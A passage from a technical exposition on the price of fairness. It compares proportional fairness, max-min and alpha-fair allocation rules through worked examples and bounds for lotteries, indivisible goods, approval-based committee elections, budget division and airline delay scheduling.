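Delay is a loss, so the planner has to convert it into a gain before applying either fair rule, for instance by counting the minutes that an airline saves compared with a baseline schedule. The choice of baseline determines which outcome counts as zero gain, so it affects both rules.

A planner can also keep the natural units for the total and use fractions of best outcomes only inside the fair rule. Bertsimas and colleagues did this in 2011, and Cao, Ding and Granot follow them, so their max-min theorems for unequal best outcomes are about normalised max-min. The rule then expresses the idea that everyone should get the same share of what they could have had. Rawls instead compared how well off people are. Under the normalised rule, someone who could never have gained much counts as well treated after gaining very little.

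Normalised max-min also requires the planner to know every player's best outcome, and overstating a player's best outcome tends to raise that player's share. Proportional fairness doesn't use best outcomes.

### Raw max-min can lose almost everything

Suppose that a hospital has one course of treatment and two patients. The treatment would give patient 1 L extra years of life and patient 2 one extra year, where L is greater than 1. The hospital may hold a lottery, so the set of expected gains is

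u₁/L + u₂ ≤ 1, with neither gain negative.

The utilitarian planner treats patient 1, for a total of L years. Proportional fairness tosses a fair coin, which gives expected gains of L/2 and 1/2. Normalised max-min does the same, since each patient then has half of their best outcome. The total is (L + 1)/2, and the price is

1 − (L + 1)/(2L) = (L − 1)/(2L).

This stays below one half however large L is.

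Under raw max-min, both patients must have the same expected gain, which is L/(L + 1). The total is 2L/(L + 1), and the price is

1 − 2/(L + 1).

As L grows, this approaches 100%. With L = 10, raw max-min treats patient 2 with probability 10/11, and each patient's expected gain is about 0.91 years. The treatment would give patient 1 ten more years, but it usually goes to patient 2, who gains only one.

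For each year patient 2 gains, patient 1 loses L years. At that rate, proportional fairness rules out giving patient 2 better odds than a coin toss, but raw max-min does not. A slow and a fast station sharing a wireless channel are in the same position.

Other alpha-fair rules show how much the efficiency loss can change when α moves slightly away from 1, its value under proportional fairness. Moving one unit to patient 2 adds u₂^(−α) to the planner's objective and subtracts L × u₁^(−α). Setting these equal gives u₁ = L^(1/α) × u₂, which determines the efficiency loss for each α.

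| L | α = 1/2 | α = 1 (proportional) | α = 2 | Raw max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 45.0% | 68.4% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 49.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |

At α = 2 the total is √L, so the efficiency loss is 1 − 1/√L. As L grows, the loss approaches zero for any α between 0 and 1, one half at α = 1 (proportional fairness), and 100% for any α above 1. The ceiling of one half therefore doesn't hold for rules even slightly more averse to inequality than proportional fairness.

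### Why the scale-invariant rules cannot lose more than 1 − 1/n

Lⱼ denotes player j's best outcome. When best outcomes are equal, both fair rules give every player at least 1/n of that outcome. Dividing each player's utility by Lⱼ makes the best outcomes equal without changing the proportionally fair decision or the normalised max-min one. Player j therefore gets at least Lⱼ/n under proportional fairness and normalised max-min fairness, even when best outcomes are unequal.

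The fair total is then at least (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n. The utilitarian total is at most L₁ + … + Lₙ, because nobody can have more than their best outcome. So the fair total is at least 1/n of the utilitarian total, and the price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/n.

Raw max-min gives no such guarantee. In the hospital's lottery, patient 1 gets only 1/(L + 1) of their best outcome.

### The ceilings for unequal best outcomes

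From here on, number the players so that L₁ is the largest best outcome and Lₙ the smallest, and let S be the sum of all n. The 2011 theorem of Bertsimas and colleagues gives these ceilings:

- The price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − 1/n + Lₙ/S − [(2√n − 1)/n] × (Lₙ/L₁).
- The price of normalised max-min is at most 1 − 4S/[(n + 1)²L₁].

Both formulas reduce to the earlier ceilings when all best outcomes are equal, but they can be loose when best outcomes differ. For two players with best outcomes of 99 and 1, the max-min formula gives a ceiling of 55.1%, although the short argument above shows that the loss cannot exceed 50%.

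Cao, Ding and Granot found the exact maximum for every list of best outcomes. For proportional fairness they again treat the problem as a budget of 1, which the rule splits equally among the players. Suppose the utilitarian planner serves players 1 to m in full and nobody else. The unserved players add least to the fair total when serving any one of them fully would take the whole budget, in which case each gets Lⱼ/n. The served players add least when their unit costs are in proportion to 1/√Lⱼ. The share of the utilitarian total that survives is then

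[(√L₁ + … + √Lₘ)² + Lₘ₊₁ + … + Lₙ] / [n(L₁ + … + Lₘ)].

The worst value of m gives the ceiling, unless a problem in which the planner only partly serves player 2 is worse, which is possible only if L₂S exceeds L₁².

The max-min ceiling comes from a similar calculation. Suppose that serving the first m players uses the whole budget and that serving any one of the others would use it all as well. Bringing everyone to their best outcome would then take n − m + 1 budgets, so each player gets the fraction 1/(n − m + 1). The share kept is

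S / [(n − m + 1)(L₁ + … + Lₘ)].

This gives the ceiling, at the smallest m for which L₁ + … + Lₘ exceeds (n − m + 1)Lₘ₊₁, unless partial service of player m + 1 makes the loss larger. Partial service matters if some m satisfies

(n − m − 1)Lₘ₊₁ < L₁ + … + Lₘ ≤ (n − m + 1)Lₘ₊₁.

At the largest such m, the share kept is 4Lₘ₊₁S / [L₁ + … + Lₘ + (n − m + 1)Lₘ₊₁]².

For two players, m can only be 1, and the formulas become short. Without partial service, both shares are (L₁ + L₂)/(2L₁), so both ceilings are

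1 − (L₁ + L₂)/(2L₁) = (L₁ − L₂)/(2L₁).

Under normalised max-min, partial service drops out when L₁ is at least 2L₂. Under proportional fairness, it drops out when L₂(L₁ + L₂) is at most L₁², or equivalently when L₁ is at least about 1.62L₂. The two ceilings are therefore identical when L₁ is at least 2L₂.

| L₁/L₂ | Exact, proportional | Exact, normalised max-min | 2011, proportional | 2011, normalised max-min |
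|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 11.1% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 1.5 | 16.8% | 18.4% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| 99 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.1% | 55.1% |

At ratios of 1.5 and 2, the 2011 ceiling is higher for proportional fairness than for max-min fairness. This is because the formulas are loose, and the exact ceilings are not in that order.

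The ceilings coincide because both rules do worst on the same problem, the hospital's lottery, and make the same choice there. The formulas imply that with n players the ceilings also coincide once L₁ is at least n times L₂. Both then equal 1 − S/(nL₁), the loss when n players hold a lottery for a single prize. For nine players, eight of whom have a best outcome of 1, the exact ceilings are as follows.

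| Best outcome of the ninth player | Proportional | Normalised max-min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| 9 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| 100 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

As that player's best outcome grows, both ceilings approach 8/9, or 88.9%. Cao, Ding and Granot prove that, for any n, both ceilings approach 1 − 1/n as one player's best outcome becomes much larger than the others'. The wide gap between the two rules' guarantees for large groups therefore depends on the assumption of equal best outcomes. For a hundred players, the guarantees are 19% and 3.9% with that assumption, but both are only 1% without it.

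A player with unusually little to gain has a much smaller effect. If eight players have a best outcome of 1 and the ninth's is close to zero, the exact ceiling for proportional fairness is about 48.1%, up from 44.4% when all nine are equal. The ceiling rises because the ninth player still receives a ninth of the budget but gains almost nothing from it. The 2011 formula gives nearly 88.9% here because it depends heavily on the smallest best outcome. *Tight Bounds* recommends the exact ceiling for groups like this, in which a few players have small best outcomes that are hard to estimate.

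Both the old and new formulas give 68% here for normalised max-min. Cao, Ding and Granot show that the 2011 max-min ceiling is exact whenever slightly more than half of the players share the largest best outcome.

### A two-player problem where normalised max-min loses less

Identical ceilings leave open which rule loses more on a given problem, and with unequal best outcomes it can be proportional fairness even when there are only two players. Suppose a clinic has a fixed stock of a drug. The whole stock would give patient 1 nine more years of life. Three quarters of it would give patient 2 one more year, which is the most that patient 2 can gain. The possible gains are

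u₁/9 + (3/4)u₂ ≤ 1, with u₁ between 0 and 9 and u₂ between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Normalised max-min | 5.14 | 0.57 | 5.71 | 36.5% |
| Proportional fairness | 4.5 | 0.67 | 5.17 | 42.6% |
| Raw max-min | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 63.9% |

Proportional fairness gives each patient half of the drug. Patient 1 gets 50% of their best outcome and patient 2 gets 67%, so patient 1 is worse off by the normalised measure, despite gaining almost seven times as many years. Normalised max-min moves some of the drug to patient 1 until both have four sevenths (about 57%) of their best outcome. Patient 1 gains 0.64 years and patient 2 loses 0.10, so the total rises.

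Raw max-min instead moves the drug toward patient 2, who has fewer years and so gets as much as they can use. The remaining quarter of the stock goes to patient 1 and gives them 2.25 years.

As the previous section showed, with two players, moving away from the proportionally fair point cannot raise the total if it helps the player with the lower utility. Normalised max-min can therefore give a higher total than proportional fairness only by helping the player with the higher utility, and it helps that player only if they have the smaller fraction of their best outcome at the proportionally fair point.

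This problem is the running example with the players' numbers swapped and the utility of the player who needs more of the resource multiplied by 9. Any factor above 4/3 would have reversed the order of the two rules. As the factor grows, the efficiency loss approaches 50% under proportional fairness and 42.9% under normalised max-min. The difference is larger if patient 2 needs only half of the stock. Proportional fairness then loses 38.9% and normalised max-min 25.9%, with patient 1's best outcome still at nine years.

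The reversal depends on choosing the allocation by fractions of best outcomes but judging it by years of life. If the clinic also measured the total in fractions, proportional fairness would score 1.167 and normalised max-min 1.143, as in the running example. Rachmilevitch credits X. Cao (1982) with the general two-player result that Nash's solution lies between the normalised utilitarian point and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. With two players, proportional fairness never has the smaller total if the planner uses the same units for the max-min rule and the total.

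## Indivisible goods, committee elections and shared budgets

The worst-case ceilings assume a convex utility set, which a planner can usually get by dividing resources or holding lotteries. But goods such as houses, course places and committee seats cannot be divided, and a planner may be unable or unwilling to allocate them by lottery.

Both rules can then lose almost all of the achievable total utility. In the earlier example from the 2011 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues, either one player takes the whole resource for a utility of 1, or two players split it for 0.01 each.

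Tossing a coin for the whole resource removes the loss. A planner who faces the same decision many times can get the same averages by letting the players take turns. If the decision comes up only once, the lottery is fair only in expectation, because one player ends up with nothing.

### When no allocation passes the percentage test

On a convex set, the allocation with the largest product of utilities also passes the percentage test. Without convexity, it may not. In the example, the split has the largest product, but moving from it to (1, 0) would raise one player's utility by 9,900% and lower the other's by 100%, so the split fails the test. The other two allocations also fail, because a gain from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

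Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, showed that without any assumptions about the utility set, at most one allocation passes the percentage test, and if one does, it has the largest product of utilities. Its price of fairness is at most 1 − 1/n, because the earlier argument for that bound needs only the percentage test, not convexity.

The 50% ceiling for two players applies only when some allocation passes the test. This condition excludes the worst problems, such as the example with the split, where the loss can approach 100%. Maximising the product always gives an answer, but does not guarantee that the loss stays within 50%. From here on, "the Nash rule" means maximising the product.

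With two players, max-min fairness still never gives a larger total than proportional fairness, because the earlier argument about products did not use convexity. With three players, it can. The three-player example in Nicosia and colleagues' paper does not work as printed, because another combination of items also fits and is better for one player and worse for none. However, two options are enough to produce a reversal. Suppose a planner must build one of two roads, which give three towns utilities of (1, 2, 10) and (1.1, 1.1, 13). Switching from the first road to the second changes the utilities by +10%, −45% and +30%. These changes sum to −5%, so the first road is proportionally fair. Max-min fairness chooses the second, which has the larger total, 15.2 against 13. Proportional fairness therefore loses 14.5% of the larger total, while max-min fairness loses nothing.

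If the players are interchangeable, so that swapping any two players' utilities always gives another feasible allocation, then any allocation that passes the proportional fairness test must give everyone the same utility. If two players had utilities of 1 and 3, swapping them would bring a gain of 200% and a loss of 67%. An equal allocation that passes the test also maximizes total utility, so it loses no efficiency. In many such problems, however, no allocation passes.

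### Filling a shared capacity

Nicosia and colleagues apply these results to two players who share one unit of capacity, such as storage space or a budget. Each player has items of fixed sizes, and the planner selects items from both players that together fit within the capacity. A player's utility is the combined size of their selected items, so total utility is the amount of capacity used.

The loss depends on how large the items can be. Suppose player 1 owns an item of size 0.9 and a tiny one, while player 2 owns a single item slightly larger than 0.1, so the two larger items do not fit together. The utilitarian planner selects both of player 1's items and fills about 0.9 of the capacity. Under max-min fairness, player 2 must get something, so the planner drops the item of size 0.9 and the total falls to about 0.1. The Nash rule gives the same allocation, and no allocation passes the percentage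 test.

If every item is small, neither rule can lose much efficiency. When a planner leaves an item out, the unused capacity must be too small for that item, and therefore smaller than the largest item.

The table gives the largest possible losses. In the first two columns of losses, each player has their own items. In the last column, the planner can give any item to either player.

| Largest item | Max-min, own items | Proportional, own items | Max-min, common items |
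|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 88.9% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 20–25% |

The proportional fairness column covers only problems in which some allocation passes the percentage test. With common items, the players are interchangeable, so proportional fairness causes no efficiency loss whenever such an allocation exists.

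When each player has their own items, the two rules have the same upper limit on efficiency loss if no item is larger than 2/3. Both reach this limit when player 1 has two items of size 1/2 and player 2 has two tiny ones. Giving player 2 anything means dropping one of player 1's items, which halves the combined total. The percentage test for proportional fairness just allows this, because restoring the item would raise player 1's total by 100% and lower player 2's by 100%.

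Normalised max-min has the same ceilings as raw max-min when the players have their own items. On a particular problem, its total can be larger or smaller than under the other two rules.

### Dividing a set of indivisible goods

When goods are indivisible, the planner gives each good to one player, and a player's utility is the sum of the values they place on the goods they receive. *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Bei, Lu and colleagues, 2019) scales these values so that each player values the whole collection at 1. Every player's highest possible utility is then the same, as in the main convex theorem. If every allocation leaves someone with zero utility, the paper's version of the Nash rule gives as many players as possible a positive utility and maximises the product of those players' utilities.

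With two players, the largest loss is 33.3% under max-min fairness and somewhere between 14.8% and 20% under the Nash rule. (Bei and colleagues state prices as ratios of totals: 3/2 for max-min, and between 27/23 and 5/4 for Nash.) The following values, for three goods, nearly reach the max-min ceiling:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Player 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

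The utilitarian planner can give player 1 the first two goods and player 2 the third, for utilities of (0.99, 0.49). Max-min fairness instead gives good 1 to one player and the other two goods to the other, so that each has 0.50. This raises the lowest utility by 0.01 but reduces the total from 1.48 to 1, a loss of 32.4%. The Nash rule keeps the utilitarian allocation because switching would raise player 2's utility by only 2% and cut player 1's nearly in half. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) studies the opposite loss, the reduction in the lowest utility, which is only 2% here when the Nash rule is used instead of max-min fairness.

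The Nash rule does worse when player 1 values the three goods at 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and player 2 values them at just under 4/7, just over 1/7 and exactly 2/7. Giving player 1 the first two goods and player 2 the third yields utilities of 1 and 2/7, and the largest total, 9/7. Giving good 2 to player 2 instead yields utilities of about 2/3 and 3/7. The total is 14.8% smaller, but the Nash rule selects this allocation because the product is slightly larger, and max-min fairness selects it because the lower utility is larger.

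A short proof shows that the Nash rule loses at most 20% of the utilitarian total. Both rules always produce a total of at least 1, as explained below, so the loss can exceed 20% only if the utilitarian total is above 1.25. Neither player can get more than 1, so in that case the poorer player has more than 0.25 in the utilitarian allocation, and the richer player has less than four times as much. The product of the two players' utilities is at least as large in the Nash allocation, and two numbers with a given product have their smallest sum when they are equal. When the utilitarian ratio is at most four to one, that smallest sum is at least 80% of the utilitarian total.

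### Why both losses grow at the same rate

The advantage of the Nash rule disappears with many players. Bei and colleagues proved this with a chain of players. In a version with ten players and ten goods, player 1 values only good 1, at 1. Player 2 values good 1 at 0.99 and good 2 at 0.01, player 3 values good 2 at 0.99 and good 3 at 0.01, and so on.

The utilitarian planner gives good 1 to player 1 and gives players 3 to 10 their favourite goods. Only player 2 gets nothing, and the total is 8.93. To give player 2 something without taking good 1 from player 1, the planner must give player 2 good 2. Player 3 then needs good 3, which is player 4's favourite, and so on down the chain. Only one allocation gives every player something, with 1 for player 1 and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Max-min and proportional fairness both choose this allocation, whose total of 1.09 is 87.8% below the utilitarian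 total.

If the planner can divide the goods or raffle them, the two rules separate again on the same chain:

| | Nash rule | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole goods, no lottery | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Divisible goods or lotteries | 0.06% | 44.0% |

Proportional fairness then splits good 1 between players 1 and 2 and leaves the other players' allocations unchanged. If good 2 were transferred from player 3 to player 2, player 3 would lose 99 times as much utility as player 2 would gain, and player 3 has only twice as much utility as player 2. Max-min fairness makes that transfer anyway, then makes up player 3's loss by taking from player 4, and continues in this way until everyone has a utility of about 0.5.

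The result for whole goods depends on the second-choice goods having some value, however small. If they are worth nothing, at least one player gets zero utility under every allocation. Both rules then serve the other nine players fully and lose no efficiency. A planner who maximized only the lowest utility, ignoring the later steps of max-min fairness, would be indifferent between all allocations and could choose one with zero total utility.

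For n players, the chain can bring the surviving share of the utilitarian total as close as we like to 1/(n − 1). The share can never fall below 1/n, because the utilitarian total is at most n and the fair total is at least 1. To see why the fair total is at least 1, suppose it were lower. Each player values all the bundles together at 1, so each must value some other player's bundle more than its owner does. Draw an arrow from each player to the owner of such a bundle. Following the arrows leads to a loop, and each player in the loop can take the bundle their arrow points to. Every bundle in the loop is then worth more to its new owner than to its old one. The resulting list of utilities is better under both rules, so neither could have chosen the original allocation.

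The Nash rule's loss is larger than its best-known fairness property requires. That property, envy-freeness up to one good, means that a player who envies another would stop if one good were removed from the other's bundle. Bei and colleagues report that an algorithm by Barman, Bhaskar and Shah achieves this while keeping a share of the total that shrinks only as 1/√n. But *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) builds on a proof that the Nash rule is the only rule with this property among welfarist rules, which rank allocations purely by the players' utilities. The paper shows that this holds even if the property allows removing any fixed number of goods. A planner who wants both the fairness property and the 1/√n rate therefore probably needs a procedure that isn't welfarist. The paper also mentions a rival welfarist rule, MHW, which can have advantages over the Nash rule in total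 utility.

Max-min fairness loses no efficiency compared with the Nash rule when goods are indivisible and every player values each one at either 0 or 1. A result in *Envy-freeness and maximum Nash welfare for mixed divisible and indivisible goods* (2023) implies that the two rules then produce the same utilities, though different players may get them. Neither rule gives a good to a player who has no use for it when another player wants it, so both reach the largest total utility. A player's utility here is the number of wanted goods they get, without Bei and colleagues' scaling.

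For divisible goods, computers can find the Nash allocation efficiently by solving a convex optimisation problem. For indivisible goods, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), even approximating it closely is computationally hard, and the best efficient algorithm guarantees about 69% of the highest possible geometric mean of the utilities. The efficiency loss under the exact Nash allocation may therefore differ from the loss under an allocation that a planner can compute.

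### Electing a committee

In an approval election, each voter approves any number of candidates, and a rule selects a committee of k members. If a voter's utility is the number of committee members they approve of, total utility is the number of approvals the committee receives. The utilitarian committee therefore consists of the k candidates with the most approvals.

Lackner and Skowron (2018), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules*, calculated what share of that total several other rules are certain to keep. Two of them resemble the two fair rules:

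- Proportional approval voting gives a committee 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t points for each voter who approves of t members, and selects the committee with the most points. It keeps at least 1/(2 + √k) of the approvals, and its exact guarantee is no higher than 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k, where ⌊√k⌋ is √k rounded down.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule selects the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve of. Its guarantee is exactly 1/k.

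With nine seats, proportional approval voting therefore guarantees somewhere between 20% and 55.6% of the approvals, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule guarantees 11.1%.

The 55.6% comes from an election with nine equal groups of voters. Three groups all approve the same nine candidates, and each of the other six approves one candidate of its own. The utilitarian committee is the nine shared candidates. Proportional approval voting gives each of the six small groups its candidate and leaves three seats for the large bloc. Counting one voter from each group, total approvals fall from 27 to 15. This 44.4% loss equals the convex theorem's upper bound on the loss from proportional fairness with nine players.

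Much of this loss follows from proportional representation itself. Lackner and Skowron show that the upper limit of 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k applies to any rule that gives a party its proportional number of seats, rounded down. The survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports a limit of 2/√k for every rule that satisfies a basic condition called justified representation.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule applies only the first step of max-min fairness. When voters' utilities are whole numbers, that step makes the number of voters with no approved member as small as possible. Max-min fairness then does the same for voters with one approved member, then two, and so on. Every max-min committee is therefore also a Chamberlin–Courant committee, and keeps at least 1/k of the approvals.

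The extra steps do not improve that guarantee. Suppose that there are ten seats, 991 voters approve the same ten candidates, and nine other voters each approve one candidate of their own. The utilitarian committee has 9,910 approvals. A committee that represents everyone must include the nine candidates with a single supporter and one shared candidate, so it has 1,000 approvals. Max-min fairness and the Chamberlin–Courant rule both choose such a committee and lose 89.9% of the approvals. Proportional approval voting elects the ten shared candidates and loses none, because the tenth shared candidate adds 991/10 points to the committee's score, while a candidate with a single supporter adds one.

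The analogy between proportional approval voting and the Nash rule fails for voters with no representative. An additional member adds 1/(t + 1) points for a voter who already has t, which is close to the percentage gain of 1/t when t is large. But a voter's first member adds only one point, whereas the logarithm of that voter's utility rises from minus infinity. In the election with 991 like-minded voters, maximising the product of the utilities would therefore require representing all nine of the others, and would also lose 89.9%. More generally, under Bei and colleagues' convention for zeros, the Nash rule always leaves as few voters as possible unrepresented, so it has the same 1/k guarantee as max-min fairness. Proportional approval voting has a better guarantee because it can leave a few voters unrepresented.

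Lackner and Skowron also describe a family of rules similar to alpha-fairness. The first committee member a voter approves of adds 1/p to the committee's score, the second adds 1/p², the third 1/p³ and so on. With p = 1 this is the utilitarian rule, and as p grows it approaches Chamberlin–Courant.

The experiments used 500 random elections and 243 derived from real rankings. Proportional approval voting kept a larger share of approvals than the Chamberlin–Courant rule, as the guarantees suggest. However, the experiments excluded elections in which some committee was almost ideal for both total approvals and representation, so the results do not show how much the rules lose in an ordinary election.

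### Dividing a shared budget

When a city divides its budget among projects, it can fund each project in part, so the utility set is convex without a lottery. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) studies voters who each approve some of m projects and whose utility is the share of the budget spent on those projects. A utilitarian planner spends the whole budget on the project with the most approvals.

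In one example, three voters approve project a and each also approves a different one of b, c and d. A fourth voter approves b, c and d but not a. The Nash rule spends 62.5% of the budget on a and 12.5% on each of the others, which gives the first three voters a utility of 0.75 each and the fourth 0.375. Max-min fairness spends 40% on a and 20% on each of the others, which gives everyone 0.6. Total utility is highest when the whole budget goes to a, and it falls short of that maximum by 12.5% under the Nash rule and 20% under max-min fairness. A seven-voter example in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) has a wider gap, with losses of 16.7% under the Nash rule and 30% under max-min fairness.

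Michorzewski and colleagues prove that the share of the utilitarian total that the Nash rule guarantees is between 2/√m − 2/m and 2/√m. Max-min fairness guarantees a share of exactly 1/m.

The bound for the Nash rule follows from how it treats groups. Suppose that s of the n voters all approve some project, and compare the Nash division with spending the whole budget on that project, which would give each of them a utility of 1. By the percentage test, the reciprocals of their current utilities sum to at most n, so their average utility is at least s/n. A group's combined utility is therefore at least s²/n. Now form one group from the supporters of the most popular project, another from the supporters of the most popular project among the remaining voters, and so on. If the groups have a₁, a₂, …, aₘ members, the share kept is at least

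(a₁² + … + aₘ²)/(a₁n).

The efficiency gap between the two rules is smallest when one project has a modest lead and the remaining voters are evenly scattered. Suppose that four voters approve a park and 16 other voters each approve a different project. The Nash rule spends a fifth of the budget on the park and a twentieth on each of the others, for a total utility of 1.6 out of a possible 4, a loss of 60%. Max-min fairness divides the budget equally among the 17 projects and loses 70.6%.

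No fair rule could do much better in such cases. Michorzewski and colleagues show that any rule that gives every voter a utility of at least 1/n has a guarantee of at most 2/√m. Another rule gives each voter an equal part of the budget and spends it on the most popular project that voter approves. This rule does at least as well as the Nash rule on every profile, though its worst-case limits are the same.

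Max-min fairness has a lower guarantee because it does not depend on how many people support a project. As *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) points out, voters who approve the same projects count as a single voter. If 91 of 100 voters want a park and the other nine each want a different project, max-min fairness gives each project a tenth of the budget and loses 89.0% of the highest possible total welfare. The Nash rule gives the park 91% of the budget and loses 8.9%.

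The table compares the guaranteed shares for problems of size 100. Size means the number of players in the first two rows, seats in the third and projects in the last.

| Problem | Nash rule or its analogue | Max-min or its analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Convex set, equal best outcomes | 19% | 3.9% |
| Indivisible goods | about 1% | about 1% |
| Committee election | 8.3–19% | 1% |
| Shared budget | 18–20% | 1% |

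In committee elections and shared budgets, there is again a gap between a share that shrinks with the square root of the size and one that shrinks with the size itself. The gap does not appear for indivisible goods, and it would not appear in elections if the planner used the Nash rule itself instead of proportional approval voting.

For shared budgets, guarantees based on the number of projects can be much stronger than those based on the number of voters. The convex theorem, whose guarantees depend on the number of voters, also applies to shared budgets because every voter could have a utility of 1. With a million voters, it guarantees only 0.2% of the utilitarian total under the Nash rule and 0.0004% under max-min fairness. If those voters are choosing among 16 projects, the bounds of Michorzewski and colleagues raise the guarantees to at least 37.5% and 6.25%. With four voters and four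 projects, the convex theorem gives stronger guarantees of 75% and 64%, compared with 50% and 25% from the project-based bounds.

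## Calculations for flights, transplants and income tax

To estimate how much a planner would lose on an ordinary problem, which the ceilings and constructed examples do not show, a few researchers have fitted a model to data and solved it under both rules. In the flight and transplant models below, the efficiency loss is 0.5 to 8 percentage points larger under max-min fairness than under proportional fairness. Each figure applies to one model and one measure of utility, and changing the measure can affect the result more than changing the rule.

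### Sharing out flight delays

When bad weather reduces the capacity of American airports and airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration decides which flights to hold back. It rations slots by schedule, so flights keep their original order. In their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues report that optimisation could cut total delay by close to 10%. The agency had not adopted any such proposal, partly because none addressed how the airlines would share the savings.

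The players in their case study are four airlines, which operate about 4,000 flights a day between 54 airports. The data come from two days of severe weather, 13 May 2005 and 27 July 2006. For each time step, the model places every flight at an airport or in a sector of airspace, without exceeding the capacity of either or the speed of the aircraft. A minute of delay in the air counts as 1.5 minutes on the ground, because it burns more fuel and is less safe. An airline's utility is the number of minutes it saves compared with rationing by schedule.

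The savings on 13 May 2005 were as follows.

| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 802.5 | 862.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% |
| Proportional fairness | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 6.6% |
| α = 2 | 930 | 945 | 945 | 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 | 7.6% |
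| Max-min fairness | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 | 8.5% |

The utilitarian schedule leaves airline 1 with as much delay as before. Moving from it to the max-min schedule cuts airline 1's delay by 967.5 minutes and adds 1,327.5 minutes in total to the other three, so airline 1 gains 0.73 of a minute for each minute they lose. This ratio is much higher than on the line of ten links, where the long flow gained a tenth of what the short flows lost. On 27 July the ratio was higher still, at 0.89, and the efficiency loss was 5.2% under proportional fairness and 5.6% under max-min fairness.

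On each day, max-min fairness gives all four airlines the same saving. Shum and Sung proved that an equal allocation never has a larger total than the proportionally fair one, so max-min fairness could not have produced the larger total in these calculations. The gap was 2.0 percentage points on the first day and 0.4 on the second.

### The same flights, counted by passenger

Bertsimas and colleagues repeated the calculation after multiplying each flight's delay by its number of passengers. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so their best outcomes were about 1.6 times as large. The table gives the prices of fairness under both measures, with upper bounds from the theorem for four players and from its extension to unequal best outcomes.

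| α | Flights, May | Flights, July | Ceiling, flights | Passengers, May | Passengers, July | Ceiling, passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| ∞ | 8.5% | 5.6% | 36.0% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 53.3% |

The losses are 16% to 27% of their upper bounds with flight delays and 50% to 62% with passenger delays. The paper cites the passenger-delay figures as evidence that bad cases can arise in practice.

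The efficiency loss from proportional fairness on 13 May more than tripled, from 6.6% to 22.7%, although the schedule seems to have stayed the same. Under proportional fairness, the passenger minutes saved are about 85 times the flight minutes for airlines 1 and 2, and about 136 times for airlines 3 and 4. An unchanged schedule is expected because the rule is scale-invariant. The loss rose because the utilitarian planner now concentrates on the two airlines with fuller planes and saves no time for the others.

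Raw max-min moves savings towards the airlines with fewer passengers until each airline saves 99.5 thousand passenger minutes. Normalised max-min would roughly keep the schedule that saves every airline 967.5 flight minutes, because the airlines' best possible savings in flight minutes are nearly equal. At 85 and 136 passengers per flight, that schedule saves about 428 thousand passenger minutes, an efficiency loss of about 26%. Comparing airlines of different sizes in raw passenger minutes therefore accounts for about five of the eight percentage points of efficiency loss between proportional fairness and raw max-min.

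The size of the efficiency loss also depends on the baseline. Rationing by schedule would have caused 46,821 minutes of delay on 13 May. The utilitarian schedule reduces this to 42,591 minutes and the max-min schedule to 42,951. The max-min schedule therefore gives up 8.5% of the minutes the utilitarian schedule saves, but its total delay is only 0.8% higher.

Flights are indivisible, so the utility set is not exactly convex and the ceilings are only approximate guides here. On 27 July, moving from the proportional schedule to the utilitarian one changes the four airlines' savings by percentages that sum to +0.3%, so the proportional schedule narrowly fails the percentage test.

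Bertsimas and colleagues nevertheless advise the agency to choose α from the ceilings instead of from past days. Airlines would argue over which days to use, and a future storm might resemble none of them. Following this advice on 13 May would have done little harm. At α = 2, which they chose to balance the two kinds of loss, the total is 7.6% below its maximum and the lowest saving is 3.9% below its maximum. A planner who had the day's results might have preferred α = 1, where the losses are 6.6% and 7.8%.

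The advice works less well for a planner who only wants to keep the loss below 20%. At α = 0.5, one of the paper's suggestions for this planner, the loss is only 5% of flight minutes, and full max-min fairness would also have stayed well within the limit. If the loss is measured in passenger minutes, however, even proportional fairness would have exceeded the limit on both days.

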